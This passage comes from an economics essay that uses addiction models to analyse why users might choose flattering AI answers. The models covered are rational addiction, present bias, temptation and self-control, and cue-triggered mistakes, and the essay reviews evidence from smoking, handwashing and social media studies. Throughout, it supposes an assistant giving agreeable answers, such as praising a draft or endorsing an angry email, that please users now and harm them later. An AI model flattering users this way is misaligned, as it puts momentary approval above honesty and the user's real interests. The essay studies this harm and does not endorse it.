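If they don't start, they will decline the agreeable answer next week as well, and the total is zero. So the planner starts.

Next week this user will be at −1, worse off than someone who never began, but taking the assistant away would leave them at −3. Becker and Murphy mean this situation when they say that unhappy addicts would be unhappier without the addictive good.

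Now suppose the company announces that next week's agreeable answers will carry a charge worth 2 units. The second answer would then bring a net gain of zero, so it no longer makes up for any of the harm. Starting is worth

2 + 0.95 × (−3 + 0) = −0.85

The planner gives up the agreeable answer at once, although it is still free this week. This is an anticipatory response, meaning a change in consumption today caused by news of a future price. A smaller charge would have been enough, because the planner stays away at anything above about 1.1 units, even though a user who already had the habit would pay up to 2.

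| User | Value of starting with no charge | Value of starting with the charge announced | What the user does this week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner who counts everything | +1.05 | −0.85 | Starts, but stops on hearing of the charge |
| User who ignores all later effects | +2 | +2 | Starts either way |
| User who counts the later harm but not the habit | −0.85 | −0.85 | Declines either way |

A user who foresees the harm of an agreeable answer but not the habit it forms is more cautious than the planner, who foresees both. The planner accepts the harm only because a second agreeable answer will soften it, so the price of that second answer matters a great deal to them.

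People with a habit consume more when they have consumed more in the past, whether or not they foresaw the habit, so data on past consumption can't separate planners from people who never look ahead. Only planners who recognize the habit adjust their consumption today in response to a future price. Becker and Murphy treat this as a major way to tell the two groups apart, and they predict that the response grows with the length of the notice, since people who hear early have more time to let the habit fade.

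### Cigarettes and the future-price test

Becker and Murphy already had some evidence that smokers consider the future. They cite an estimate that by 1975, the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although the diseases it causes were decades away for them. These declines are hard to reconcile with complete disregard for the future, but they do not show that people foresee their own habits, since people only had to believe that smoking was dangerous to smoke less.

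In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) later tested whether lower past and future prices raise current smoking. Their results tended to support both effects. They also found that smoking responds almost twice as strongly to a lasting price change in the long run as in the short run, as we would expect if the habit stock takes time to adjust. An earlier version of the work, which Becker and Murphy cite, estimated the long-run price elasticity at about 0.6, meaning that a lasting 10 percent price increase eventually cuts smoking by about 6 percent.

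But the same method also produces evidence of addiction where there probably is none. Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied it to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three seemed to be rationally addictive, milk more so than cigarettes.

Economists had been testing for rational addiction with an equation that explains this year's consumption by the current price, last year's consumption and next year's consumption. They took a positive link with last year as habit and a positive link with next year as foresight. But national milk consumption changes slowly, so each year resembles the years on either side of it whether or not anyone plans ahead. In simulations, Auld and Grootendorst found that false signs of addiction were likely whenever consumption was this persistent, or when even a small part of the price variation was a response to demand. They concluded that economists often cannot use such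 data to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence.

Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, tried to fix the test by leaving next year's consumption out of the equation and looking directly at next year's price. They then reanalyzed the Canadian data that had produced the milk result.

| Product | Link with last year's consumption | Link with next year's price | Standard error of the price link |
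|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.772 | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.832 | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.751 | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Consumption of all four products is strongly persistent, but only cigarette consumption responds clearly to next year's price. It falls when that price is going to rise, as rational addiction theory predicts. This is better evidence for the theory than the original method could provide.

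Dragone and Raggi's evidence comes from one country's annual figures, which start in the 1960s and so give only a few dozen observations per product. They also checked their equation on simulated data. It never wrongly detected rational addiction when they simulated people with persistent consumption and no foresight, but those series ran for 500 periods, far longer than the real ones. When they simulated rational addicts, they used the same equation to create the data and to analyze it, which made the test easier to pass.

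Even with perfect data, the test can rule out people who never look ahead, but not people who look ahead but have self-control problems. Gruber and Köszegi showed that a smoker with present bias can also respond to future prices.

### Planned habits in a handwashing experiment

Price studies assume that people know about a coming price change, which is often doubtful. An experimenter can tell some people about a change and not others. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017), in *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*, did this with handwashing in rural West Bengal, India. They gave households soap dispensers with hidden sensors that recorded the time of each use. Some households received only the dispenser. Others also got reports on how often they washed, and a third group got the reports and tickets they could exchange for household goods. The reports and tickets stopped after four months.

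Households that received reports washed 23 percent more than those with only a dispenser, and much of the increase lasted after the reports ended, which suggests a habit. To test for planning, the researchers told some households, chosen by lottery, two months in advance that monitoring would begin. Those households washed 39 percent more than households that were not expecting it, and the gap widened as the date approached. In the model, they were building up the habit because they expected handwashing to be worth more later.

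Households that knew their tickets would later triple, however, washed no more beforehand than those that didn't know. Hussam and colleagues consider this consistent with the theory, because the larger reward raised handwashing by only 8 percent when it came, which gave people little to prepare for. In the published version, *Rational Habit Formation* (2022), they again conclude that people plan their handwashing habits.

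This is stronger evidence of foresight than the cigarette studies provide, because the news was assigned at random. But news of monitoring seems to have raised handwashing more than monitoring itself did, which is puzzling because we would normally expect a future reward to have a weaker effect than a present one. The two figures come from different comparisons, so they may not conflict, but the announcement may also have worked in another way, such as by making people think about handwashing more often.

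Handwashing is a good habit that takes effort now and brings a benefit later. With agreeable AI, the benefit would come first and the harm later. People who prepare for a habit they want may still not notice themselves forming one that is pleasant from the start.

An experiment like the one Allcott and colleagues ran on social media would be fairly simple to run with AI. Researchers could tell a random half of an agreeable assistant's users that it will become frank in a month. If those users saw affirmation as habit-forming and expected to miss it, they would start asking for less of it now. Others might hurry to ask their questions before the change, so the researchers would need to separate the two effects. They could perhaps do this by looking only at questions that people could not have asked earlier or later.

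### Elster's and Rogeberg's objections

Critics of rational addiction mostly accept that addicts respond to prices. *Getting hooked* (Elster and Skog, 1999), a collection of essays on addiction and rationality, argues that addicts can make choices and react to incentives, but rejects Becker's view that addiction results from rational choice. If this is right, even clear evidence that smokers respond to prices doesn't settle whether smoking was a good plan.

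The philosopher Jon Elster argued that Becker's theories are conceptually incoherent, both in *More than Enough* (1997), a review of a book by Becker, and in later work. The economist Ole Rogeberg, a critic of rational addiction himself, has disputed that charge.

Skog (1999), in a chapter of *Getting hooked*, observes that addicts often say they want to stop and then continue, even though rationality requires at least acting on one's preferences. Becker and Murphy explain this by comparing addicts to single people who say they want to marry but can't. On their account, addicts will quit when they find a way to do it that brings long-term benefits greater than the short-term pain. That is possible, but then nothing an addict says about wanting to quit could count against the theory.

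This is close to the complaint in Rogeberg (2004), *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*. In the theory, a person deciding whether to light a cigarette has already planned every cigarette, jog and television program for the rest of their life, taking into account how each affects the enjoyment of the others. Rogeberg considers this so far from the truth that the theory can't explain why anyone is addicted. He also argues that the theory is too flexible to be proved wrong. Depending on their assumptions, economists have used it to derive consumption that rises, falls, cycles or moves chaotically, and quitting that is sudden or gradual.

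The charge that no evidence could count against the theory seems too strong. Milk, eggs and oranges failed Dragone and Raggi's version of the test, and cigarettes could have failed it too. But the handwashing experiment illustrates Rogeberg's worry. Households that prepared for monitoring supported the theory, and the researchers say that households that did not prepare for larger rewards supported it too. Their explanation of the second result is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if they could say beforehand how large a reward has to be before people prepare for it.

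Rogeberg's other objection matters more for agreeable AI. He allows that the theory may predict some behavior well, but denies that we could learn anything about addicts' welfare from its success. In a comment on a blog post by the statistician Gelman (2009), he imagines a theory in which rubber balls bounce to relieve unpleasant internal pressure. Even if the theory predicted every bounce, we would still know nothing about the wellbeing of rubber balls. Similarly, even if Becker and Murphy's equations closely fit a company's usage data, the company could not conclude that its users are better off with an agreeable assistant, because the equations assume that people choose what is best for them.

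Gelman doubts that one model fits everyone. He suggests that some people want to quit and can't, while others may be addicted in something like Becker and Murphy's sense, and that a realistic model might mix the two. The same could be true of people who use agreeable AI. If so, we could learn little about any particular user from the average response to a future price.

### Regret after a reasonable gamble

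In Becker and Murphy's model, addicts foresee the effects of their consumption, so it is hard to see why they would regret starting. *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1995) drops the assumption that people know how a good will affect them. In its model, an addictive good harms some people more than others, and people don't know at first how susceptible they are. They start with a belief about their own risk and revise it as they consume. Each choice is the best one given their beliefs at the time, but some people still become addicted and regret starting.

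Suppose an agreeable answer is worth 2 units today and does no later harm to most people, but leaves a susceptible person 6 units worse off next week. With a discount factor of 0.95, someone who thinks they have a probability *q* of being susceptible values the answer at 2 − 5.7*q*, and accepts it if *q* is below about 0.35. A user who correctly believes the risk is one in five expects a gain of 0.86 and takes the answer. One in five such users turns out to be susceptible and loses 3.7 units overall. Their regret doesn't show that they chose badly, because they judged the risk correctly and the expected gain was positive.

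The beliefs may be wrong. Someone who estimates their risk at one in ten when it is actually one in two expects a gain of 1.43, when the correct figure is a loss of 0.85. Orphanides and Zervos conclude that the people most likely to fall into a harmful addiction are those prone to it who believe "it could not happen to them".

This seems to describe some AI users plausibly. People may well think that flattery affects others more than themselves. They could also learn from experience more slowly than drinkers, who get hangovers. A user who follows flattering advice may never connect a lost friendship with the assistant that encouraged the quarrel, and so could keep using it for a long time without discovering that they had lost the gamble.

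Regret alone therefore can't show whether a user's self-control failed. What the user does about future temptation is better evidence. Becker and Murphy contrast their model with theories in which a person is divided and one side tries to restrain the other, for example by joining Alcoholics Anonymous. The addict in their model follows a single consistent plan. That person might pay for something that makes quitting less painful, such as a course or a substitute, but would have no reason to pay just to make an agreeable assistant unavailable next week.

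## Present bias and the demand for commitment

A user who gives extra weight to the present may want a frank answer next week but ask for an agreeable one when next week comes. A user who foresees this has a reason to restrict their own later choice, which economists call a commitment. A rational addict has no use for commitment, so demand for it is a sign of a self-control problem.

### Discounting that slows with distance

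*Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) traces the modern version of this idea to psychologists who studied animals in the 1960s and 1970s. These psychologists proposed that animals discount delayed outcomes hyperbolically, meaning that an outcome loses value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. A simple version divides the value by 1 + *kt*, where *t* is the delay and *k* sets the steepness. If *k* is 0.4 a week, the first week of delay takes 29 percent off the value, the second takes 22 percent off what is left, and the tenth takes 8 percent. Under exponential discounting, every week takes off the same percentage.

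Economists mostly use an approximation, which Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, a 1997 paper on saving, called quasi-hyperbolic. It multiplies everything after the present by an extra factor β:

*u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …)

If β is 1, this is ordinary exponential discounting. If β is below 1, the person has present bias. They compare any two future weeks using δ alone, but they compare this week with next week using βδ. When a future week becomes the present, it gains weight relative to all later weeks, so a plan that looked best in advance may no longer look best.

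The approximation is easier to work with than the hyperbolic curve. O'Donoghue and Rabin think it may also be closer to the psychology, because most of the bias seems to favor the present over any later time. They admit that few studies compare the two forms directly.

### The angry email in advance and on the day

In the earlier example, an agreeable answer about an angry email brought 6 more units of satisfaction today than a frank one and 8 fewer next week. A planner with a weekly discount factor of 0.95 declined it. Suppose another user has the same discount factor but a β of 0.7. On the day, the agreeable answer is worth

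6 − (0.7 × 0.95 × 8) = 6 − 5.32 = +0.68

so the user asks for it. A week earlier, both the pleasure and the regret lie in the future, and β applies to both:

0.7 × [(0.95 × 6) − (0.95² × 8)] = −1.06

The same user would therefore have rejected it. With these numbers, the reversal happens for any β below about 0.79. If β is 0.7, the user counts 5.32 of the 7.6 units of discounted harm, and the remaining 2.28 units are the internality.

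Present bias changes this user's choice only when next week's loss is between about 6.3 and about 9 units. Below that range they want the agreeable answer both in advance and on the day, and above it they reject that answer both times. A user with present bias might therefore ask for frank advice about a medical symptom and flattery about an email, even if they like flattery equally in both cases.

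A β of 0.7 is a fairly strong bias. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi consider weekly discount rates of 10 to 30 percent reasonable for small rewards, and infer that β is at least 0.7. With a β of 0.8, the user in the example would just manage to keep to the plan.

Only the advance choice distinguishes this user from the impatient planner in the first table. The planner also wants the agreeable answer when choosing a week ahead, since its net value is then (0.70 × 6) − (0.70² × 8) = +0.28.

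There is also reason to doubt that many people are impatient planners. As O'Donoghue and Rabin point out, someone who always cares 1 percent more about each day than the next would give a day one year away less than 3 percent of today's weight. At the impatient planner's weekly discount factor of 0.70, that day would count for about a hundred-millionth as much as today, and nobody with such preferences would save for retirement or finish a degree. A person with present bias can be impatient this afternoon and still reasonably patient about next year. With a more realistic weekly discount factor of 0.999, the user with a β of 0.7 still reverses their preference, at +0.41 on the day and −1.39 in advance.

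The length of "now" is less clear. The examples here use weeks, but a user decides what to ask an assistant in seconds and may regret it within the hour. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that a month of spending data may reflect 30 daily decisions, each with a small present bias, and that a model with monthly periods would then make people look far more impatient than they are. Fitting a model with weekly periods to an AI company's weekly usage totals could produce the same error.

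### Users who foresee the reversal and users who don't

How people respond to their present bias depends on whether they know they have it. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* distinguishes sophisticated people, who correctly predict their future preferences, from naive people, who expect their future preferences to match their current ones.

A week ahead, a sophisticated user expects to ask for the agreeable answer and considers that outcome 1.06 units worse than a frank one, so they would accept up to 1.06 units of trouble now to lock the assistant's setting in advance. A naive user also prefers the frank answer but expects to choose it when the time comes, so they see no reason to commit. A partially aware user may not commit either. If their β is 0.7 but they believe it is 0.85, they predict that they will value the agreeable answer at −0.46 on the day and choose the frank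 one.

The commitment also has to be hard to reverse. On the day, our user would gain 0.68 units by switching back to agreeable answers, so a setting they can change in a few seconds will not restrain them. A setting that takes a day or a week to change would work better, because the user would then be choosing between two future outcomes, which they do patiently.

Knowing one's weakness can make it worse when there is no way to commit. Suppose a writer will ask an assistant to praise a draft only once. The praise is worth 4 units this week, 6 next week and 9 the week after, when the draft is nearly finished. The writer has a β of 0.6 and otherwise doesn't discount.

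A planner with no bias would wait for the 9 units. A naive writer also plans to wait, since 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 is more than 4, but gives in a week later, when 6 units now beat 5.4. A sophisticated writer knows they will give in next week, so waiting is worth only 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to them. They take the 4 units now and end up worst off.

O'Donoghue and Rabin find that people who foresee their own self-control problems generally do worse when the reward comes first and the cost later, but do better when the task is unpleasant and they are tempted to put it off. Agreeable answers please at once, so we can't assume that warning users about their weakness will help unless they can also do something about it. *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) similarly finds that awareness may reduce or increase overconsumption of addictive products, depending on the environment.

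### Why future prices can't separate the models

Users with present bias still care about the future, so they can respond to news of a future price as a planner does. In the earlier two-week example, an agreeable answer was worth 2 units this week and led to a loss of 3 next week, when a second agreeable answer would add 2. A user with a β of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.95 weights next week by 0.76, so starting is worth 2 + 0.76 × (−3 + 2) = +1.24. If the company announces a charge worth 2 units for the second answer, starting is worth 2 + (0.76 × −3) = −0.28, and the user stops at once, as the planner did in that example.

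The user with present bias gives up the agreeable answer only if the charge is above about 1.6 units, compared with 1.1 for the planner. But a planner with a discount factor of 0.76 would behave exactly like that user, because over two weeks only the product of β and δ matters. To tell the two apart, we would need to see how people respond to price changes at several distances in time.

Gruber and Köszegi tried to do this for smoking. They collected the dates when American states passed cigarette tax increases and when the increases took effect, and looked at smoking in between. Earlier studies had relied on prices a year ahead, but states had passed only 8 of 160 tax changes that far in advance.

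Cigarette sales rose before tax increases took effect because people stocked up. In California, sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before the tax went from 10 to 35 cents. But smoking itself fell. Birth records, which note how much each mother smokes, suggest that news of a tax increase large enough to raise prices by 10 percent cut smoking by nearly 2 percent before the increase took effect.

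The smokers in this group therefore look ahead. But when Gruber and Köszegi added β to Becker and Murphy's model, it still predicted the same kind of response. They could in principle have estimated β by comparing responses to tax changes one month away and two months away, but their estimate for all the months together was only 2.3 times its standard error, too imprecise to divide further.

The two models nevertheless have very different consequences. Gruber and Köszegi put the harm that smokers do to themselves at around $30 a pack, about 100 times the estimated harm to others. A smoker with present bias takes only part of this harm into account, and Gruber and Köszegi calculate that even a modest bias would justify a tax at least a dollar a pack higher.

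### Commitments and broken plans

Better evidence comes from how people restrain themselves and whether they carry out their plans. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make it less unpleasant not to smoke, from self-control devices, which make smoking itself less attractive. People with time-consistent preferences would generally have no use for a self-control device, yet smokers bet with friends that they will quit, or tell people they are trying so that failure will be embarrassing. In one study, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit.

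Broken plans are a sign of naivety. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 percent of them had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, those who expected to stop were about as likely to be smoking five years later (74 percent) as those who expected to continue (72 percent). Adult smokers tried to quit every eight and a half months on average, and 54 percent of serious attempts failed within a week. Gruber and Köszegi acknowledge that smokers might be trying to quit to find out how hard it is, but doubt that people learn so slowly.

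A choice that looks like a commitment may instead come from a wrong prediction about one's own behavior. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider people who buy snacks in small packages although large ones are cheaper per snack. They might be trying to limit how much they eat at home. But they might also believe, each time, that they won't want many snacks there, in which case they are naive and the small package is a mistake. Similarly, a user who takes a cheap AI plan with a low message limit may want the limit, or may just expect to use the assistant less than they do.

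Companies can also undermine commitments. Gruber and Köszegi imagine a firm that sells a shot that makes smoking painful, and a second firm that sells a drug that cancels its effect. A frankness setting that users can't quickly undo would face the same problem, since they could open a competitor's assistant in another window.

### Wanting commitment with stable preferences

Models of present bias treat a person as a series of selves who disagree. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) instead explains the demand for commitment without assuming that preferences change. In its main example, someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch picks a vegetarian restaurant because a hamburger on the menu would be tempting at noon. Even if they would resist the hamburger, resisting takes effort, so they are better off without it on the menu.

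In their model, people rank menus as well as the items on them. The value of a menu *A* is

*U*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*)

where both maximums are taken over the items on the menu. Here *u* is how good an item would be if it were the only one available, and *v* is how tempting it is. The person chooses the item with the highest sum of the two. The cost of self-control is the gap in *v* between the most tempting item and the one they choose.

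Suppose a frank answer has a *u* and a *v* of 0, while an agreeable answer has a *u* of −1.6, the long-run loss in the email example. If the agreeable answer's *v* is 1, its *u* and *v* sum to −0.6, which is less than the frank answer's 0. The user therefore chooses the frank answer but incurs a self-control cost of 1. The menu with both answers is worth −1, compared with 0 for the frank answer alone, so the user would give up as much as 1 unit to remove the agreeable answer. If the agreeable answer's *v* is 3, its sum is 1.4 and the user chooses it. The menu is then worth −1.6, the same as if only the agreeable answer had been available.

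The two theories differ in the first case. A sophisticated user with mild present bias who expects to choose the frank answer anyway has no reason to pay for a commitment. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, such a user may still pay, because resisting an assistant that is always ready to flatter takes effort. A company that looked only at the answers users chose would conclude that this user likes frankness and would miss the effort of resisting flattery.

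The theories also judge welfare differently. O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend long-run utility, which sets β to 1 and so judges choices as people do in advance. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, object that this separates welfare from choice, because a policy could then count as good for people who would never choose it. Their own model would be wrong if it implied that smokers should favor a higher cigarette tax and smokers voted against it. By this standard, we should believe that users want protection from an assistant's agreeable answers only if they would choose it before being tempted.

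This demanding standard seems too strict for naive users, who would turn down protection because they wrongly think they don't need it. For users who know themselves well, both approaches often imply that removing the option helps, but they can differ on milder measures. Gruber and Köszegi's model supports a tax. In *Harmful addiction*, where Gul and Pesendorfer extend their approach to drugs, taxes lower welfare, while prohibition may raise it. A plausible reason is that a tax leaves the temptation in place and charges people for giving in.

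### An experiment with social media

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) is the most complete test of these ideas on a digital product. In spring 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, through advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which the average participant spent 153 minutes a day.

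To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. They announced the bonus three weeks before it began.

| Three-week period | Bonus | Change in daily use compared with people not offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | Announced | 5 minutes less |
| During the bonus | $2.50 an hour | 56 minutes less |
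| First three weeks after | None | 19 minutes less |
| Next three weeks | None | 12 minutes less |

People cut their use of these apps by 56 minutes, or 39 percent of normal use, in return for a modest payment. Their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that it was habitual.

Someone planning ahead would have started cutting back before the bonus began, to let the habit fade. Participants cut back by only about 5 minutes a day, mostly just after the announcement, when the news may have been on their minds. In the second half of the period before the bonus, the drop was about 2 minutes. Allcott and colleagues calculate that full foresight would have produced a drop of 16 minutes, so the later drop was 12 percent of that.

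To measure self-control, the experiment let a separate random group set daily time limits for each app. A new or changed limit took effect the next day. Most people could override a limit once they reached it, usually after a wait of up to 20 minutes, but some could not override it at all. Nobody was paid to set limits, yet 78 percent still had limits in the last three weeks that would have restricted their earlier level of use. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

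People also used these apps about 6 minutes a day more than they predicted, even though each survey first reminded them of their recent use. This suggests they were somewhat naive. Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants underestimated their temptation by about a quarter.

### Where the 31 percent comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. Limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. The estimate is about twice as large because it includes the effect of habit, which builds up over time. Based on the bonus results, an extra minute a day over one three-week period leads to about a third of a minute a day in the next, and to smaller amounts after that. Once habit has fully adjusted, the total effect is 1.96 times the original one, or about 48 minutes a day.

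The 31 percent is thus a projection from a model, and one result doesn't fit that model well. If limits gradually weakened the habit, their effect should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people's motivation may have faded or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. However, they also assumed that the limits removed all self-control problems, which probably makes the estimate too low. Most of their alternative calculations gave higher figures.

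Participants also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a summary for policymakers by the same researchers, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The researchers put the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to what participants would pay for limits. They also stress that people can overuse a product and still be much better off with it than without it.

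### Projection bias

Participants responded only weakly to the coming bonus, even though they knew they had a habit. When the researchers asked them to predict their use after the bonus ended, they correctly expected it to stay lower.

Allcott and colleagues attribute this to projection bias, the tendency to choose as if one's tastes will stay the same. A common example is shopping for the week while hungry. Both present bias and projection bias lead people to consume too much of a habit-forming good. Someone with present bias may know exactly how their tastes will change but give the later effects less weight because they are later, while someone with projection bias does not take the change into account.

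In the full-price example from the rational addiction model, a planner counted 0.40 units of later harm from each agreeable answer. A user with a β of 0.7 counts 0.28 units. A user who takes into account only 10 percent of the habit's effects, roughly the share Allcott and colleagues estimate for their participants, counts 0.04 units.

| User | Value an answer must exceed when choosing for now | Value it must exceed when choosing for next month | Wants to restrict next month's choice |
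|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.40 | 0.40 | No |
| Present bias, β of 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.40 | Yes, if they foresee the change |
| Projection bias | 0.04 | 0.04 | No |

The user with projection bias does the most harm to themselves but has no wish to be restrained, because they would make the same choice in advance as in the moment. If a company offered a frankness setting and few users chose it, the company therefore could not conclude that its users had no problem.

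Participants in the social media experiment seem to have had both biases. The limits they set suggest a self-control problem that they partly recognized, and their failure to prepare for the bonus suggests projection bias. Telling such people that agreeable answers are habit-forming might not change much, since these participants already knew their apps were habit-forming.

### Whether people really want the limits

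Some people may accept a commitment without wanting one. If 100 people have no use for a limit but one in five carelessly accepts it, 20 of them will appear to want it. Others may accept because they think the researchers hope they will. Allcott and colleagues cite an exercise study by Carrera and colleagues, which found that both carelessness and a wish to please could explain why people signed up for commitment contracts.

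Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants set limits and kept them for 12 weeks, rather than making a single choice about an unfamiliar contract. Participants who set tight limits also tended to say they felt addicted and wanted to use their phones less, which we would not expect if they were answering at random. A separate measure, based on how much people valued the bonus as an incentive, implied even larger self-control problems.

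This is good evidence against carelessness, because someone who set a limit by mistake would notice when an app stopped working. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that participants wanted to please the researchers. The surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched the screen time they called ideal, and the researchers think that merely offering the feature would have had less effect. Only about 5 percent of the people they surveyed already used an app to limit their phone use. Some of the gap may exist because the available apps are poor or people don't know about them, but it suggests that ordinary demand for commitment is lower than 78 percent.

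Users spent about half of the time freed by the limits in other apps on the same phone. People who restrict one source of temptation may therefore replace part of it with another.

### From screen time to agreeable answers

Even if we accept these results in full, time on social media is a different good from agreeable answers. People overuse social media mainly by spending too much time on it, and they can see how much time they have spent. A user of an agreeable assistant may spend no more time with it than with a frank one but still get too much agreement, which screen-time reports don't measure.

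In the social media study, more than half of participants said they used their phones too much, and participants wanted on average to reduce their Facebook use by 22 percent. For present bias to explain a preference for agreeable AI, users would similarly have to want frankness, at least when thinking ahead. People do say that they value truthfulness in AI, but such a general statement is easy to make and doesn't commit them to hearing criticism of their own conduct.

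The harm also differs, because much of the harm from scrolling is lost time, whereas a single agreeable answer can do damage without any habit. Present bias could still explain why someone asks for such an answer, since it requires only an immediate pleasure and a later harm. But the part of the 31 percent that comes from habit would not apply to agreeable AI unless affirmation is also habit-forming.

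A direct test would ask users on Sunday how frank they want the assistant to be about personal matters that week, and ask again when they bring it a problem. It would also offer a random half the option of locking in their Sunday answer. Some people would change their minds for good reasons, such as needing more comfort than they had expected after a quarrel. But users who couldn't predict their needs would switch in both directions, whereas present-biased users would switch mainly from frank to agreeable. If users who often switched that way also chose the lock, it would be hard to describe their switching as rational.

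## Cue-triggered choice and the gap between wanting and liking

Some users might switch from frank to agreeable answers only after a quarrel or a bad day. Present bias doesn't explain this pattern well, because it gives immediate pleasure the same extra weight on good and bad days. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) proposes a theory in which circumstances matter. It assumes that addicts often consume by mistake, that experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they know this and try to manage it.

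### Hot mode and cold mode

In the model, a person makes each decision in one of two modes. In cold mode, they consider every option and its consequences, including how today's choice will affect their future mistakes. In hot mode, they consume the addictive good whatever the consequences. A cue, such as a place or smell they associate with past use, can switch them from cold to hot mode, and past use makes the switch more likely.

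The person's preferences are the same in both modes, but in the hot mode the cue narrows their attention to the good and the pleasure it gives, so they overlook consequences that would otherwise have stopped them. Hot-mode consumption is therefore a mistake by the person's own standard.

*Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002), an earlier version of the article, describes the evidence behind these assumptions. In experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel and colleagues, children could have a small prize at any time or wait for a better one. They waited much longer when the experimenters covered the small prize, although covering it told them nothing new. Similarly, reminding recovering addicts of consequences they already know can stop them from using, at least for a while. If people always acted on their preferences, such a reminder should make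 no difference.

Smokers also fail to carry out their intentions. In 2000, 70 percent of smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41 percent stopped for at least a day to try, but only 4.7 percent lasted more than three months.

Some of the evidence fits more than one theory. For example, addicted Vietnam veterans relapsed much less often than other young addicts. Bernheim and Rangel think this was because, after returning home, the veterans came across fewer reminders of drug use, while Becker and Murphy attributed it to the end of wartime stress.

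### Planning around one's own mistakes

In the model, a person starts each period in cold mode and chooses what to do. They can go to a party where the drug is available, which is enjoyable but likely to trigger hot mode. They can avoid most cues by staying at home with a book. Or they can enter a rehabilitation center, which costs more but makes the drug unavailable for that period. Cues then occur at random. If one triggers hot mode, the person uses the drug unless they are in rehabilitation. If none does, they decide in cold mode whether to use it.

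In the model, a number called the addictive state represents past use. It rises by one step after use and falls by one after abstention. The chance of entering hot mode is higher at the party than at home, and a higher addictive state either raises that chance or leaves it unchanged. Someone who has never used the drug cannot enter hot mode.

Let *b* be the immediate benefit of using the drug, and let Δ*V* be how much worse off the person is if they start the next period one step up instead of one step down. With the discount factor δ, a person in cold mode uses the drug deliberately if

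*b* ≥ δΔ*V*

so today's benefit has to cover the future cost. Otherwise they intend to abstain, and have to decide how hard to try. If the drug is equally pleasant in both places, staying at home is better than going to the party when

(*p*ₑ − *p*ₐ)(δΔ*V* − *b*) > *u*ₑ − *u*ₐ

Here *p*ₑ and *p*ₐ are the chances of entering hot mode with exposure to cues (the party) and with avoidance (staying home), and *u*ₑ and *u*ₐ are how enjoyable the two activities are without the drug. The left side is the reduction in the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss from a mistake. The right side is the enjoyment the person gives up.

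When using the drug by mistake would do little harm, people go to the party and hope to abstain, which Bernheim and Rangel call half-hearted abstention. As the potential harm grows, they start to avoid cues and may eventually enter rehabilitation. But the harm from one more use can level off, for example once someone has lost their job and friends. Such a person may stop trying to abstain and go back to using the drug deliberately.

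In this theory, past use raises the chance of a mistake, so use can increase even if the benefit *b* stays the same or falls. Rational addiction, by contrast, requires past consumption to increase the gain from the next unit. This theory is therefore easier to apply to agreeable AI, because there is little evidence that past affirmation makes further affirmation more valuable.

The theory assumes that people in cold mode predict their future mistakes perfectly, but participants in Allcott and colleagues' social media experiment did not. Users who don't expect to make mistakes have no reason to avoid the cues that trigger them.

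### The angry email in hot mode

In the angry email example, the agreeable answer brought 6 more units than a frank one today but 8 fewer next week, for a net value of −1.6 at a weekly discount factor of 0.95. Suppose a user faces one such choice a week, declines the agreeable answer in cold mode and always accepts it in hot mode.

If the chance of hot mode is 20 percent, the user picks the agreeable answer 20 percent of the time, and the expected loss is 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 units a week. If use raises the chance to 50 percent, the user picks it half the time, and the expected loss rises to 0.80 units a week. A company would see this user's demand for agreement more than double, even though the user valued the agreeable answer at −1.6 throughout.

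A lapse also makes later lapses more likely. Suppose the chance of hot mode is 50 percent in the week after an agreeable answer and 20 percent in the week after a frank one. Let *D* be the extra loss, now and later, from starting a week with the higher chance. Then

*D* = 0.3 × (1.6 + 0.95*D*)

which gives a *D* of about 0.67. The full cost of a lapse is therefore 1.6 + (0.95 × 0.67), or about 2.24 units.

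A cold-mode user who understands this would sometimes refuse flattery even when it does no direct harm. If praise for a harmless hobby project strengthens the trigger in the same way, the user should accept it only if it is worth at least 0.64 units. Bernheim and Rangel similarly suggest that many people never try hard drugs because they fear a downward spiral.

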